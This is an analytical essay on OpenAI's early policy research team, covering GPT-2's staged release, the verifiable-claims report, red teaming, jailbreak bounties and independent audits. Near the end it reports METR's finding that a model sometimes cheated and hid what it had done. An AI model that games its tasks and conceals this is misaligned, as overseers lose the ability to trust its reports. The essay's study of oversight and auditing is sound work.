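# Assessments of the record and influence of OpenAI's early policy research team

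## The team, its work and where its members went

OpenAI's policy research team was a small group that studied the social effects of artificial intelligence and how to govern it. Its members worked on when developers should publish a model, how outsiders can check developers' claims about their systems, and how governments could oversee the industry. The team formed around 2017, about two years after OpenAI launched as a nonprofit research laboratory. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, led it first. Miles Brundage, an academic researcher on technology policy, led it later, until OpenAI disbanded its final version in October 2024.

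Much of the praise for the team comes from people who belonged to it or worked with it. Brundage, in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, credited the teams he had led with "a lot of really important work" on how OpenAI deploys its models, and with influential research. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who had co-written two of Brundage's best-known reports, called Brundage's departure the "end of an era", according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on the AI industry. Clark went on to co-found Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, put Clark's fortune at an estimated $23.3 billion after Anthropic's stock market flotation, and noted a revocable pledge to give 80% of the equity to charity. People in these positions may still judge the team correctly,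 but assessing it also requires evidence from other sources.

### A research group inside a company

Technology companies usually deal with governments through lobbyists. Clark described this arrangement in *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a February 2019 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A company sends someone who "speaks policy", perhaps a former politician, who then talks to a technical colleague back at the office. The colleague knows little about how legislation is made, the lobbyist knows little about where the technology is going, and both end up less informed than they could be. Clark instead tried to be a "translator", and spent perhaps half his time explaining to policymakers the technical trends over a horizon of four or five years. Brundage and Amanda Askell, a philosopher on the team, produced much of the underlying research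 and briefed officials only occasionally.

Clark's job overlapped with public relations more than his own account suggests. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes him as managing communications around OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, its 2019 text-generating model. He also testified about the model before the US Congress in June 2019. Speaking to reporters and legislators about an employer's product is part of what a public affairs office does, even when the policy director doing it also runs a research group.

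The policy research team was also separate from OpenAI's technical safety staff, who worked on the behaviour of the models themselves. The Superalignment team, for example, worked on how to make superintelligent systems safe until OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. The policy research team studied what developers and governments should do with a given model. Here too, some people did both kinds of work. The Berkman Klein Center's *Amanda Askell*, a profile from her time at OpenAI, lists "safety via debate" among her topics. This is a technical proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge which is right. Dario Amodei, a technical researcher who later became Anthropic's chief executive, co-signed some of the policy work.

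The early team was also new when it became famous. Brundage was still at Oxford in February 2018 and joined OpenAI later that year. Askell joined in November 2018, according to the encyclopedia entry *Amanda Askell*, straight after a doctorate in philosophy. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, Brundage had been there less than a year and Askell about three months.

Brundage started as a research scientist on what OpenAI then called the Policy team, became Head of Policy Research and finished as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Brundage used "readiness" to mean the ability of the company and the outside world to handle increasingly capable systems safely. When he became Senior Advisor, he began advising OpenAI's executives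 and board.

According to Fortune (2024), Brundage announced on a Wednesday in October 2024 that he would leave OpenAI that Friday, citing limits on what he could publish among his reasons. OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team, moving its economists under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and everyone else to other teams. Some of the team's projects went to Josh Achiam, who was building a new Mission Alignment team.

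The main outputs, in order:

- **February 2018:** a report on malicious uses of AI, written with researchers from many other institutions, most of them outside OpenAI.
- **February 2019:** the announcement of GPT-2 without the full model, and a paper on the policy implications.
- **2019:** a paper by Askell, Brundage and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield on cooperation between AI developers, which Girl Geek X's *Amanda Askell* lists among her work of the period.
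- **August 2019:** a report on what had happened in the six months since the GPT-2 announcement.
- **April 2020:** a report on "verifiable claims", statements about AI systems that outsiders can test against evidence.
- **From 2022:** OpenAI's programme of external red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave before its release, and its first system cards, documents that describe a model's risks and the tests it went through.
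- **2023 and 2024:** papers on regulating the most capable models, on AI agents and on compute governance, the use of computing power as a point of control over AI.

For the red teaming programme and the system cards, the credit to the team rests on Brundage's own account.

### The Malicious Use report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was only partly OpenAI's work. It reports the findings of a workshop held at Oxford in February 2017 and of the research that followed. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Clark, Dario Amodei and Michael Page. Brundage, the first author, was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on long-term risks, and Shahar Avin, the second, was at Cambridge.

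The authors considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and they expected it to change attacks in three ways. First, AI would make familiar attacks cheaper. Spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a message tailored to one victim, takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many poor ones. Automating the research and writing would largely remove the need to choose. Second, AI would make new attacks possible, such as imitating a particular person's voice or steering a swarm of drones too large for any human team to direct. Third, attacks in general would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

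One of the examples was software that finds flaws in other software and writes code to exploit them. The Decoder reports that in 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers and built working exploits. The authors were right about where AI hacking was heading, but tools this capable arrived about three years after their five-year window closed. They had said, however, that the scenarios were illustrations and that AI hacking tools might take some time to outdo humans.

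At the time, machine learning researchers shared most of their results by default, often with code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether some findings should be published late or not at all, and they listed options to study. These included assessing risk before publication, sharing results only among vetted organisations, and "central access", in which customers use a capability through a provider's service without getting the technical details. Central access is close to what is now called API access, in which people use a model through the developer's servers without holding its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Brundage and colleagues recommended none of these options outright. They added that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for secrecy when the real motive is competition, and that anyone who reduces openness should give their reasons in public.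 A year later OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and explained why.

### Anthropic and the other destinations

Clark left OpenAI in December 2020 and emerged a few months later as a co-founder of Anthropic, alongside Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former colleagues. Askell left in 2021 to join them, as Valentine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2026) recounts. Their reasons for leaving are contested. The Obsolete Newsletter repeats reports that the founders had tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over safety concerns, and adds that Anthropic disputes this. Within months, the policy research team had lost its director and one of the two colleagues who had appeared with him to discuss GPT-2. Brundage stayed for nearly four more years.

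Clark was still Anthropic's head of public benefit in September 2026, when the American broadcaster NPR covered his views in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026). In that role he leads the Anthropic Institute, which researches the effects of powerful AI. Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of AI companies; Lawfare's *Miles Brundage* lists him as executive director. Two other members of the early team, Cullen O'Keefe and Girish Sastry, signed a January 2026 AVERI paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which lists O'Keefe at the Institute for Law and AI and Sastry as independent.

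Gretchen Krueger and Irene Solaiman were also early members of the team. Krueger was one of five corresponding authors on the 2020 report. Solaiman was the lead author of the August 2019 report on GPT-2 and later joined Hugging Face, which hosts openly downloadable models.

Jade Leung and Rosie Campbell came later. Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety rules for the API, then moved to Policy Research. She left in late 2024, after the AGI Readiness team disbanded, because she no longer saw a place there for her kind of work. Leung was at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*. She then became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models before their release, and in August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser.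 The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) is the source for her most recent posts.

| Name | Role and years at OpenAI | Next post | Latest position | Source for latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team of 2017 to 2020** | | | | |
| Jack Clark | Policy Director, until December 2020 | Co-founder of Anthropic | Head of Public Benefit, Anthropic (September 2026) | Inskeep and Al-Waheidi |
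| Amanda Askell | Research scientist in ethics and policy, 2018 to 2021 | Anthropic | Leads the team shaping the character of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot (October 2026) | Valentine |
| Miles Brundage | Research scientist, then head of the team, then senior adviser, 2018 to 2024 | Founder of AVERI | Executive director, AVERI | Lawfare |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Researcher, there by April 2020 | Institute for Law and AI | The same (January 2026) | Brundage and colleagues, 2026 |
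| Girish Sastry | Researcher, there by April 2020 | Independent | The same (January 2026) | Brundage and colleagues, 2026 |
| **Later joiner** | | | | |
| Jade Leung | Governance Lead, 2021 to 2023 | Chief technology officer, UK AI Security Institute | Vice-Chair of the Institute and Security Advisor to the government's AI Taskforce (September 2026) | Cabinet Office |

The Obsolete Newsletter reviewed four papers that Brundage co-authored in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there in October 2024. The count includes technical staff and may include some people twice.

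### Whether the careers show influence

One member of the small research team went on to co-found a leading AI company and another to head an auditing institute, while a former OpenAI governance lead now helps run the British government's AI testing body. The table does not necessarily measure what the team achieved, since OpenAI may have hired people who were already on their way to such posts.

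Leung is the clearest example. Before joining OpenAI she had co-founded GovAI, an AI governance research centre then based at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and served as its head of research and partnerships (GovAI, *Jade Leung*). That background made her a natural candidate for a government post on AI with or without her two years at OpenAI. She was still at Oxford when she signed *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), the report on verifiable claims, and Clark had left OpenAI by the time she arrived. It is also unclear whether she belonged to the policy research team. The AI Security Institute says she led OpenAI's "Governance team", while Brundage names the teams he ran as Policy Research and AGI Readiness.

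Her time at OpenAI probably did help her. The AI Security Institute mentions it in its one-sentence description of her, and National Technology News put "former OpenAI executive" in its headline. A government that has to negotiate with AI companies has good reason to want someone who has worked in one. But anyone senior at OpenAI would have had the same advantage, which comes from the company's name and from having seen how it works inside, so it is weak evidence that the team's ideas were influential.

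A fair test would compare the members with similar people who never joined, and the author lists of the two big reports allow a crude version of that comparison. Helen Toner was at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, in 2018, had moved to a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology by 2020, and later sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Charlotte Stix was at a Dutch university when the 2020 report came out and by 2026 was at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Neither was on the policy research team, but both had careers much like those of people who were. Two examples are weak evidence, and later author lists leave out people who left the field. The table has the same weakness, because anyone who draws up such a list starts with the members who became prominent.

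The team plausibly changed Askell's career more than Leung's or Brundage's, because she came to OpenAI from a thesis on the ethics of infinite worlds and the team was her way into work at an AI company. But she now teaches Claude how to behave, which is far from policy research, and it would be a stretch to credit the team with Claude's character.

What former members work on is better evidence of the team's influence than how senior they are. The first recommendation in the 2020 report was a task force on independent audits of AI systems. Brundage now runs an institute devoted to such audits, with two former teammates among his co-authors, so that line of work continued after the team ended. The resemblance at Anthropic is looser. When Anthropic announced its Institute, it kept the research staff under Clark separate from a Public Policy organisation that promotes the company's positions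 in Washington and elsewhere. Clark had described roughly the same division in 2019, and he may have brought the idea from OpenAI. But the Institute also absorbed three research teams that Anthropic already had, and other companies could arrive at the same division without knowing about OpenAI's.

Even the agenda was older than the team that made it known. The 2018 report already called for red teaming, and it proposed studying central access to models, security features built into AI chips, and the monitoring of hardware and other inputs to AI. Those are most of the subjects the team worked on over the next six years, and the lead author wrote them down while employed by Oxford. Ten of the 2018 report's 26 authors also signed the 2020 report, and only ten of the later report's 59 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation. Researchers in a network centred on Oxford and Cambridge already knew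 one another and shared a set of proposals before OpenAI hired some of them.

Working at OpenAI also gave the team's members something no university institute had: a state-of-the-art model whose release they could help decide, and a company whose practices they could try to change. If the team had an influence distinct from that of its members and their friends, it would have come from this position. Assessing anything the team did means asking whether the team did it first, whether others adopted it, and whether it would have happened without the team. Dates can usually settle the first question. The second requires finding out what other developers and governments did and whom they credited. There is only indirect evidence on the third, such as what people elsewhere were already proposing and what companies without such a team ended up doing.

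## Whether the staged release of GPT-2 worked and what it changed

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. A user types a few lines and the model continues them, at its best coherently for a page or more. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to concern that people might use such models to write fake news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abusive posts and spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead, then three larger ones over the next nine months.

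Clark and Brundage, both members of the policy research team, were among the seven people who signed the announcement. Brundage was listed first on the May update, which introduced the term "staged release" for publishing a family of models one at a time, usually from small to large, and studying the effects of each before deciding on the next.

### The four steps

People usually learn how a technology affects society only after it has spread too far to withdraw. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane interprets the GPT-2 release as OpenAI's attempt to avoid this problem by slowing the model's spread and learning about its effects faster. The thesis is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021.

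| Month in 2019 | Size of model released (parameters) | What OpenAI had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Its own staff's experiments with the model |
| May | 355 million | Its view that many others could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | First results from four research partners, and talks with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Partners' studies of credibility and extremist use, its own detection tests, and no strong evidence of misuse |

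Parameters are the model's weights, and models with more of them generally produced better text. OpenAI had originally listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

In February OpenAI had no release schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revision of the company's first stance. By November OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan", which makes the process sound more planned than it was.

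Some research was done between the release steps, though not much. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, the Middlebury Institute studied its use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. OpenAI reported in August that in one Cornell test, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, in the same post that announced the release of the 774-million-parameter model.

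Cornell researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model. But on these figures most of the gain had come with the August release, so the full model added little in November to what was already public. The other findings were less reassuring. Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

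OpenAI published anyway, saying it wanted to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, admitted that similar models already online had also contributed to the decision.

### Why the plan depended on other developers

Staged release delays a model's spread only until someone else publishes an equivalent. OpenAI acknowledged in February that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped to gain time before they did.

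During the same months, members of the policy research team were working on the general form of this problem. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked when rival companies would keep investing in safety. If being first is profitable, a company can gain by cutting its safety work to move faster, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. They may all end up in about the same order as before, but with riskier products. Askell and her coauthors argued that other industries mostly avoid this because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive to sell. These pressures were much weaker for AI companies.

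The authors then put the choice as a simple game. A company can cooperate, by maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, or defect. Let *p* be the probability it gives to its rival cooperating. Let *a* be the value to the company if both cooperate, *b* if only it does, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. Cooperating is rational when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

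Five things therefore encourage cooperation: more trust that the other side will cooperate, a larger benefit when both cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse result when both defect. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) recommends four strategies: communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, greater transparency, and incentives to meet common standards.

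The formula fits GPT-2 fairly well if cooperating means holding back an equivalent model. A lab that waited risked losing credit to one that did not (a low *b*), and whoever published first would get attention (a high *c*). OpenAI could try to raise *p* by talking to the other groups, but it wrote that it was often unclear whom to contact in another organisation or how to discuss unreleased research.

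Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's analysis fits the people involved with GPT-2 less well, because it was about companies. They thought cooperation was easier when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, since that lets them build trust and gives them reason to fear retaliation. Several of the people who could copy GPT-2 were students, and a student who uploads one model and moves on has little reason to fear retaliation from OpenAI.

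### Who copied GPT-2 and who waited

Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success". He estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. Shevlane did not work at OpenAI, but he had written a paper with Allan Dafoe, whom OpenAI thanked for comments on a draft of the GPT-2 announcement.

The first serious challenge was Grover, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published in late May. They had built it in under two months to generate fake news, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team held back the largest version, as OpenAI had, but published all the training code. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, also sent the largest model to researchers who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. Zellers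 thought keeping such models from researchers was the bigger danger, because researchers needed to study them to build defences. His team had adapted Grover to detect fake news as well as write it.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. By the next day, Clark had spoken with him on a call and explained the potential misuses in more detail than OpenAI had given in public. Leahy found Clark sympathetic but still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of superintelligent AI, then conceded to him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but argued that the norm of taking time before a release would matter for later, more dangerous systems. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to be remembered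 as the first person to break the norm.

This is the best evidence that persuasion could work, but it did little to protect anyone from GPT-2, because Leahy's model turned out to be much weaker than the original.

On 20 August OpenAI reported that nobody had publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, announced that they had released one. Their model scored slightly below the full GPT-2 on most tests and above the 774-million-parameter version. They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply, and they did not consult the policy research team. In September Salesforce, a business software company, published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users choose the style of the text, including that of an internet forum for conspiracy theories. Zellers' team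 released the largest Grover the same month, on the grounds that similar models were now available.

Shevlane's range of four to seven months probably reflects doubt about which model counts as the first equivalent to GPT-2. Grover was available by email after a little under four months, the Brown model for download after six, and CTRL after seven.

Several companies did wait. Hugging Face trained its own version and announced that it would not release a bigger model before OpenAI did. One of its employees told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model and published the code without the weights.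 According to Cameron, it wanted to avoid bad publicity.

Companies were easier to coordinate than universities because they review papers before publication, can stop a release, and employ lawyers and press officers who worry about controversy. But Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind several of the later models that large companies withheld, and his account of why NVIDIA and Microsoft held back their weights comes from an OpenAI employee.

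Google supplied computing power to people copying GPT-2. Grover, Leahy's model, the Brown model and CTRL all ran on its cloud computing service. When Leahy's hardware proved too weak and he had nearly given up, the Google team that lent computers to researchers offered him a far larger system. He valued the computing he used at about $43,000. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth, most of it wasted on extra training runs, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. He explained that Google supported such work because it had designed its own AI chips, and every research project built on them helped it compete with NVIDIA. The Google team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

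OpenAI had no way to change that incentive, but it might have done more for the researchers who wanted access. The University of Washington team asked to study GPT-2, and OpenAI offered a demonstration of one of the smaller models without the weights. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get it. Both groups then built their own models.

The evidence suggests that delaying the full GPT-2 past February prevented very little harm. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, more than two months after the Brown model went online, though some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

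### Clark's reassessment

Clark came to a similar view in *Import AI 375*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had since happened, but mostly with much better systems released much later, and that the effects had been less serious than he expected. He thought the team had gone wrong by imagining what an organisation as skilled as OpenAI would do with the model, when few such organisations exist. Abuse spread once tools became simple enough for anybody to use. Clark also conceded that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its warnings. It had tested synthetic news articles, for instance, but had nothing to back up its claim about impersonation.

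These admissions carry some weight because Clark was criticising his own best-known project. But he was also using it to argue against policies he had come to dislike in 2024, such as licences for AI developers, and by then he had co-founded a company that such licences would cover.

Clark claims that withholding GPT-2 backfired. He suspects that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong. He names Grover, CTRL and the Brown model as examples.

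The interviews support part of this. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into something mysterious and scary, which made copying it more attractive. The Brown students called their announcement *We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*. But for them and for Zellers, lack of access mattered at least as much as irritation with OpenAI. Google and NVIDIA had commercial reasons to encourage large models whatever OpenAI did. The Salesforce researchers cited scientific reproducibility and the needs of people building defences, among other reasons.

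Withholding GPT-2 did not necessarily make it spread faster, even if Clark is right about the number of copies. If OpenAI had published the full model in February, anyone could have downloaded it that day. If a dozen copies appeared six months later, withholding it still delayed access by six months. The main harm was to OpenAI's relations with other researchers, many of whom saw a publicity stunt or resented that journalists had tried the model before they could.

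Clark also argued that controlling such a model was hopeless in the long run. He took a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and estimated that the same job cost $250 in 2024. Both figures are rough, and he suggested doubling them to be safe. Salesforce researchers had put the original cost at $250,000. By any of these estimates, the price fell more than a hundredfold in five years, so no developer could have kept models of GPT-2's quality scarce for long.

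However, OpenAI was only trying to gain some months, and the leading models were getting more expensive to train while old ones got cheaper. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper, took over 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. Shevlane found no open equivalent in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3. How long a developer can hold a model back depends on how much it costs to copy, and GPT-2 was cheap enough for students with a sponsor to copy.

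### From staged release to API access

From June 2020, OpenAI gave customers access to GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing its weights in stages. This let OpenAI vet developers, scan the text going in and out, and cut off anyone who broke its rules. It could also tighten or relax those rules as it learned, whereas it could not recall copies of GPT-2 that people had already downloaded.

API access also eased OpenAI's conflict with researchers, which had damaged the GPT-2 release. Academics could experiment with GPT-3 without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy, although they could not inspect or alter the model as freely as they could have with the weights.

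A member of the policy research team told Shevlane that putting models behind an API followed up on "some unfinished business from GPT-2". The team may have seen it that way, but the API had other origins too. Cameron says it began around January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own staff, and that colleagues soon noticed it might make a product, which would also please Microsoft, a major investor. Other companies already sold AI through APIs, and a company that wants to charge for a model has to control access to it, so OpenAI would probably have built something similar without a policy research team. The team more likely contributed to the rules for using the API.

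Commercial aims could also conflict with caution. Cameron said the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and deliberately made it dull, so that it would not excite competitors. Customers with early access to the API then began posting demonstrations online, and GPT-3 became one of the most publicised AI systems of its time.

OpenAI used staged release again for CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with descriptions. Its staff had worried about surveillance. From the early release, they learned that people were using CLIP to steer programs that generate images, which had not been one of their main concerns. CLIP is a better example than GPT-2 of learning something useful between stages.

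There is less evidence that GPT-2 changed what other developers did. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include the large AI companies, held a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether labs should check for malicious uses before publishing. The guests did not agree, though one senior manager planned to look into adding such a check to their lab's review. In early 2020 Google and Microsoft each declined to publish the weights of a large language model. Google cited safety and bias, and Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision to concerns about generated text. Cameron believed that OpenAI had changed how the press covered AI, which made it more embarrassing to release a model without precautions. That is plausible, but Cameron was not a neutral judge.

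The Partnership on AI also drew up questions for researchers to answer before publishing, and Salesforce used them before releasing CTRL. Salesforce presented this as a way to bring society's values into the decision. Shevlane found that the Partnership's staff had made no recommendation and had not consulted its member organisations, and that Salesforce kept its answers confidential. Under this kind of publication norm, developers are asked to think about harm but don't have to show anyone the result.

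Developers later moved much of their testing to before release and published the results in system cards. OpenAI took an early step in this direction in November 2019, when it released the full GPT-2 model with a short "model card" describing its limits and biases. It credited the format to earlier work by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. The large change was in timing, since OpenAI had used the public release of a smaller GPT-2 model as part of the test, while a system card reports tests the developer has already run.

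### The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. As with GPT-2, the developer announced the model publicly and let a few chosen organisations use it while everyone else waited.

OpenAI's evidence of danger was a list of possible misuses of GPT-2, few of which it had tested. Anthropic, by contrast, could point to software flaws that Mythos Preview had already found and exploited, which is close to the standard that Clark said OpenAI had failed to meet in 2019.

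Anthropic was also better able to enforce its decision. It does not publish its models' weights, so it could widen or withdraw access, and students could not train a copy over a summer with borrowed computers. Rival companies might still build something comparable, and a restricted release gains time against them only until they do.

Restricting a release deals only with what outsiders might do with a model. An argument from late 2026 is that keeping a powerful model internal is itself risky, because the company can keep using it, including to build the next one, while hardly anyone outside can examine it. GPT-2 was far too weak for this to matter, but Zellers made a milder version of the complaint in 2019, when he said that researchers could not prepare for a model they could not study.

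## What became of the proposals on verifiable claims and computing power

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and again when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, most outsiders had to take the developer's description of the model on trust. The policy research team's April 2020 report on verifiable claims was about reducing that reliance. Brundage and colleagues observed that AI companies had adopted many ethics principles, but that these were non-binding and often left it unclear what a company should do. People outside a company could rarely tell whether it was following them. They drew a comparison with airline passengers, who trust the technologies, laws and institutions that keep flying safe rather than an aircraft manufacturer's publicity about safety.

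"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments, even if the evidence falls short of proof. "We delete conversations after 30 days" qualifies if someone independent can inspect the servers, but "We take privacy seriously" is too vague to qualify.

Brundage and colleagues also hoped that verification would ease the competition problem that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had described a year earlier. A company that can check whether its rival is keeping up a safety practice has less reason to drop its own. Brundage and colleagues accepted that nobody can verify every important claim, and that governments would still have to give developers the right incentives.

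The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Most of its authors worked outside OpenAI, and signing implied agreement with the whole report only for the five lead authors.

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Institutions: people's incentives and accountability | 1. Set up a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. 2. Run red teaming exercises and share the methods. 3. Pilot bounties, or rewards, for finding bias and safety flaws. 4. Share more information about AI incidents. |
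| Software: evidence about particular systems | 5. Develop requirements for audit trails, which record how a safety-critical system was built and used. 6. Support research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. 7. Develop and share tools for privacy-preserving machine learning. |
| Hardware: physical computing resources | 8. Develop security features for AI chips. 9. Measure the compute used in a single project in great detail. 10. Increase government funding of compute for academics. |

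### Red teaming, bounties and incident reports

Developers adopted red teaming more fully than bounties or incident sharing, and its link to the 2020 report is the clearest of the three. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 took its definition of red teaming from the report and cited it. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", which is the report's wording with "testing" added. The order gave no source for the definition, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

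By then the practice was routine at OpenAI. More than 100 external red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, worked with the company on its 2024 model GPT-4o. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the company listed the organisations that had tested its o3 model before release. They included the American and British government institutes, Apollo Research, and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

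Armies and computer security firms had used red teams for decades, and the 2018 report on malicious uses had already recommended them for AI. The 2020 report supplied a definition of red teaming that others could reuse, and Brundage's team could apply it to OpenAI's own models.

Red teaming does not necessarily make a claim verifiable, though. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards in April 2026 but could not verify their final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that any later changes had worked.

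Bounties have had less success. The idea comes from computer security, where companies have long paid outsiders to report bugs. In 2021 Twitter ran a contest to find bias in its image-cropping software. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 offered rewards for "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, on subjects such as biological weapons. In these later schemes the company chose both the type of flaw and the participants, whereas the 2020 report proposed bounties as a way to encourage broad scrutiny.

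The report asked developers to share information about incidents voluntarily, and lawmakers have since gone further. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, but that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Aviation has had incident reporting for decades, and the idea had other advocates in AI at the time of the report. The researcher Sean McGregor and the Partnership on AI launched a public database of AI incidents in late 2020.

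Companies also share some incidents privately. Before METR (2026) published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told METR about internal cases of undesirable behaviour. METR concluded from these cases and its own observations that the model sometimes cheated and hid what it had done. METR found the disclosure reassuring because a company that catches and reports this behaviour would probably also catch worse behaviour. But this reasoning holds only if OpenAI shares the worst cases too, which METR cannot easily check.

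### How far audits have come

Researchers were auditing AI systems before the team took an interest. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis products from outside and found that the products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A third-party audit, as the 2020 report uses the term, goes further because the auditor also sees information the company does not publish.

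Outside tests of unreleased models have become common since GPT-4. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments made in partnership with developers from March 2023 to September 2026. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was one of ten people at OpenAI who co-wrote the 2020 report, although her work there was on technical safety.

METR has also examined companies as a whole. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote the public report, but each company decided which of its own non-public information could appear.

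*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover a particular system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally unfeasible for now. They recommend level 1 as a baseline for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

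Staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, co-wrote the paper with Brundage, whose institute promotes audits. They have an interest in more demand for audits. But they gave their own field's best efforts the lowest rating, which makes that rating easier to believe.

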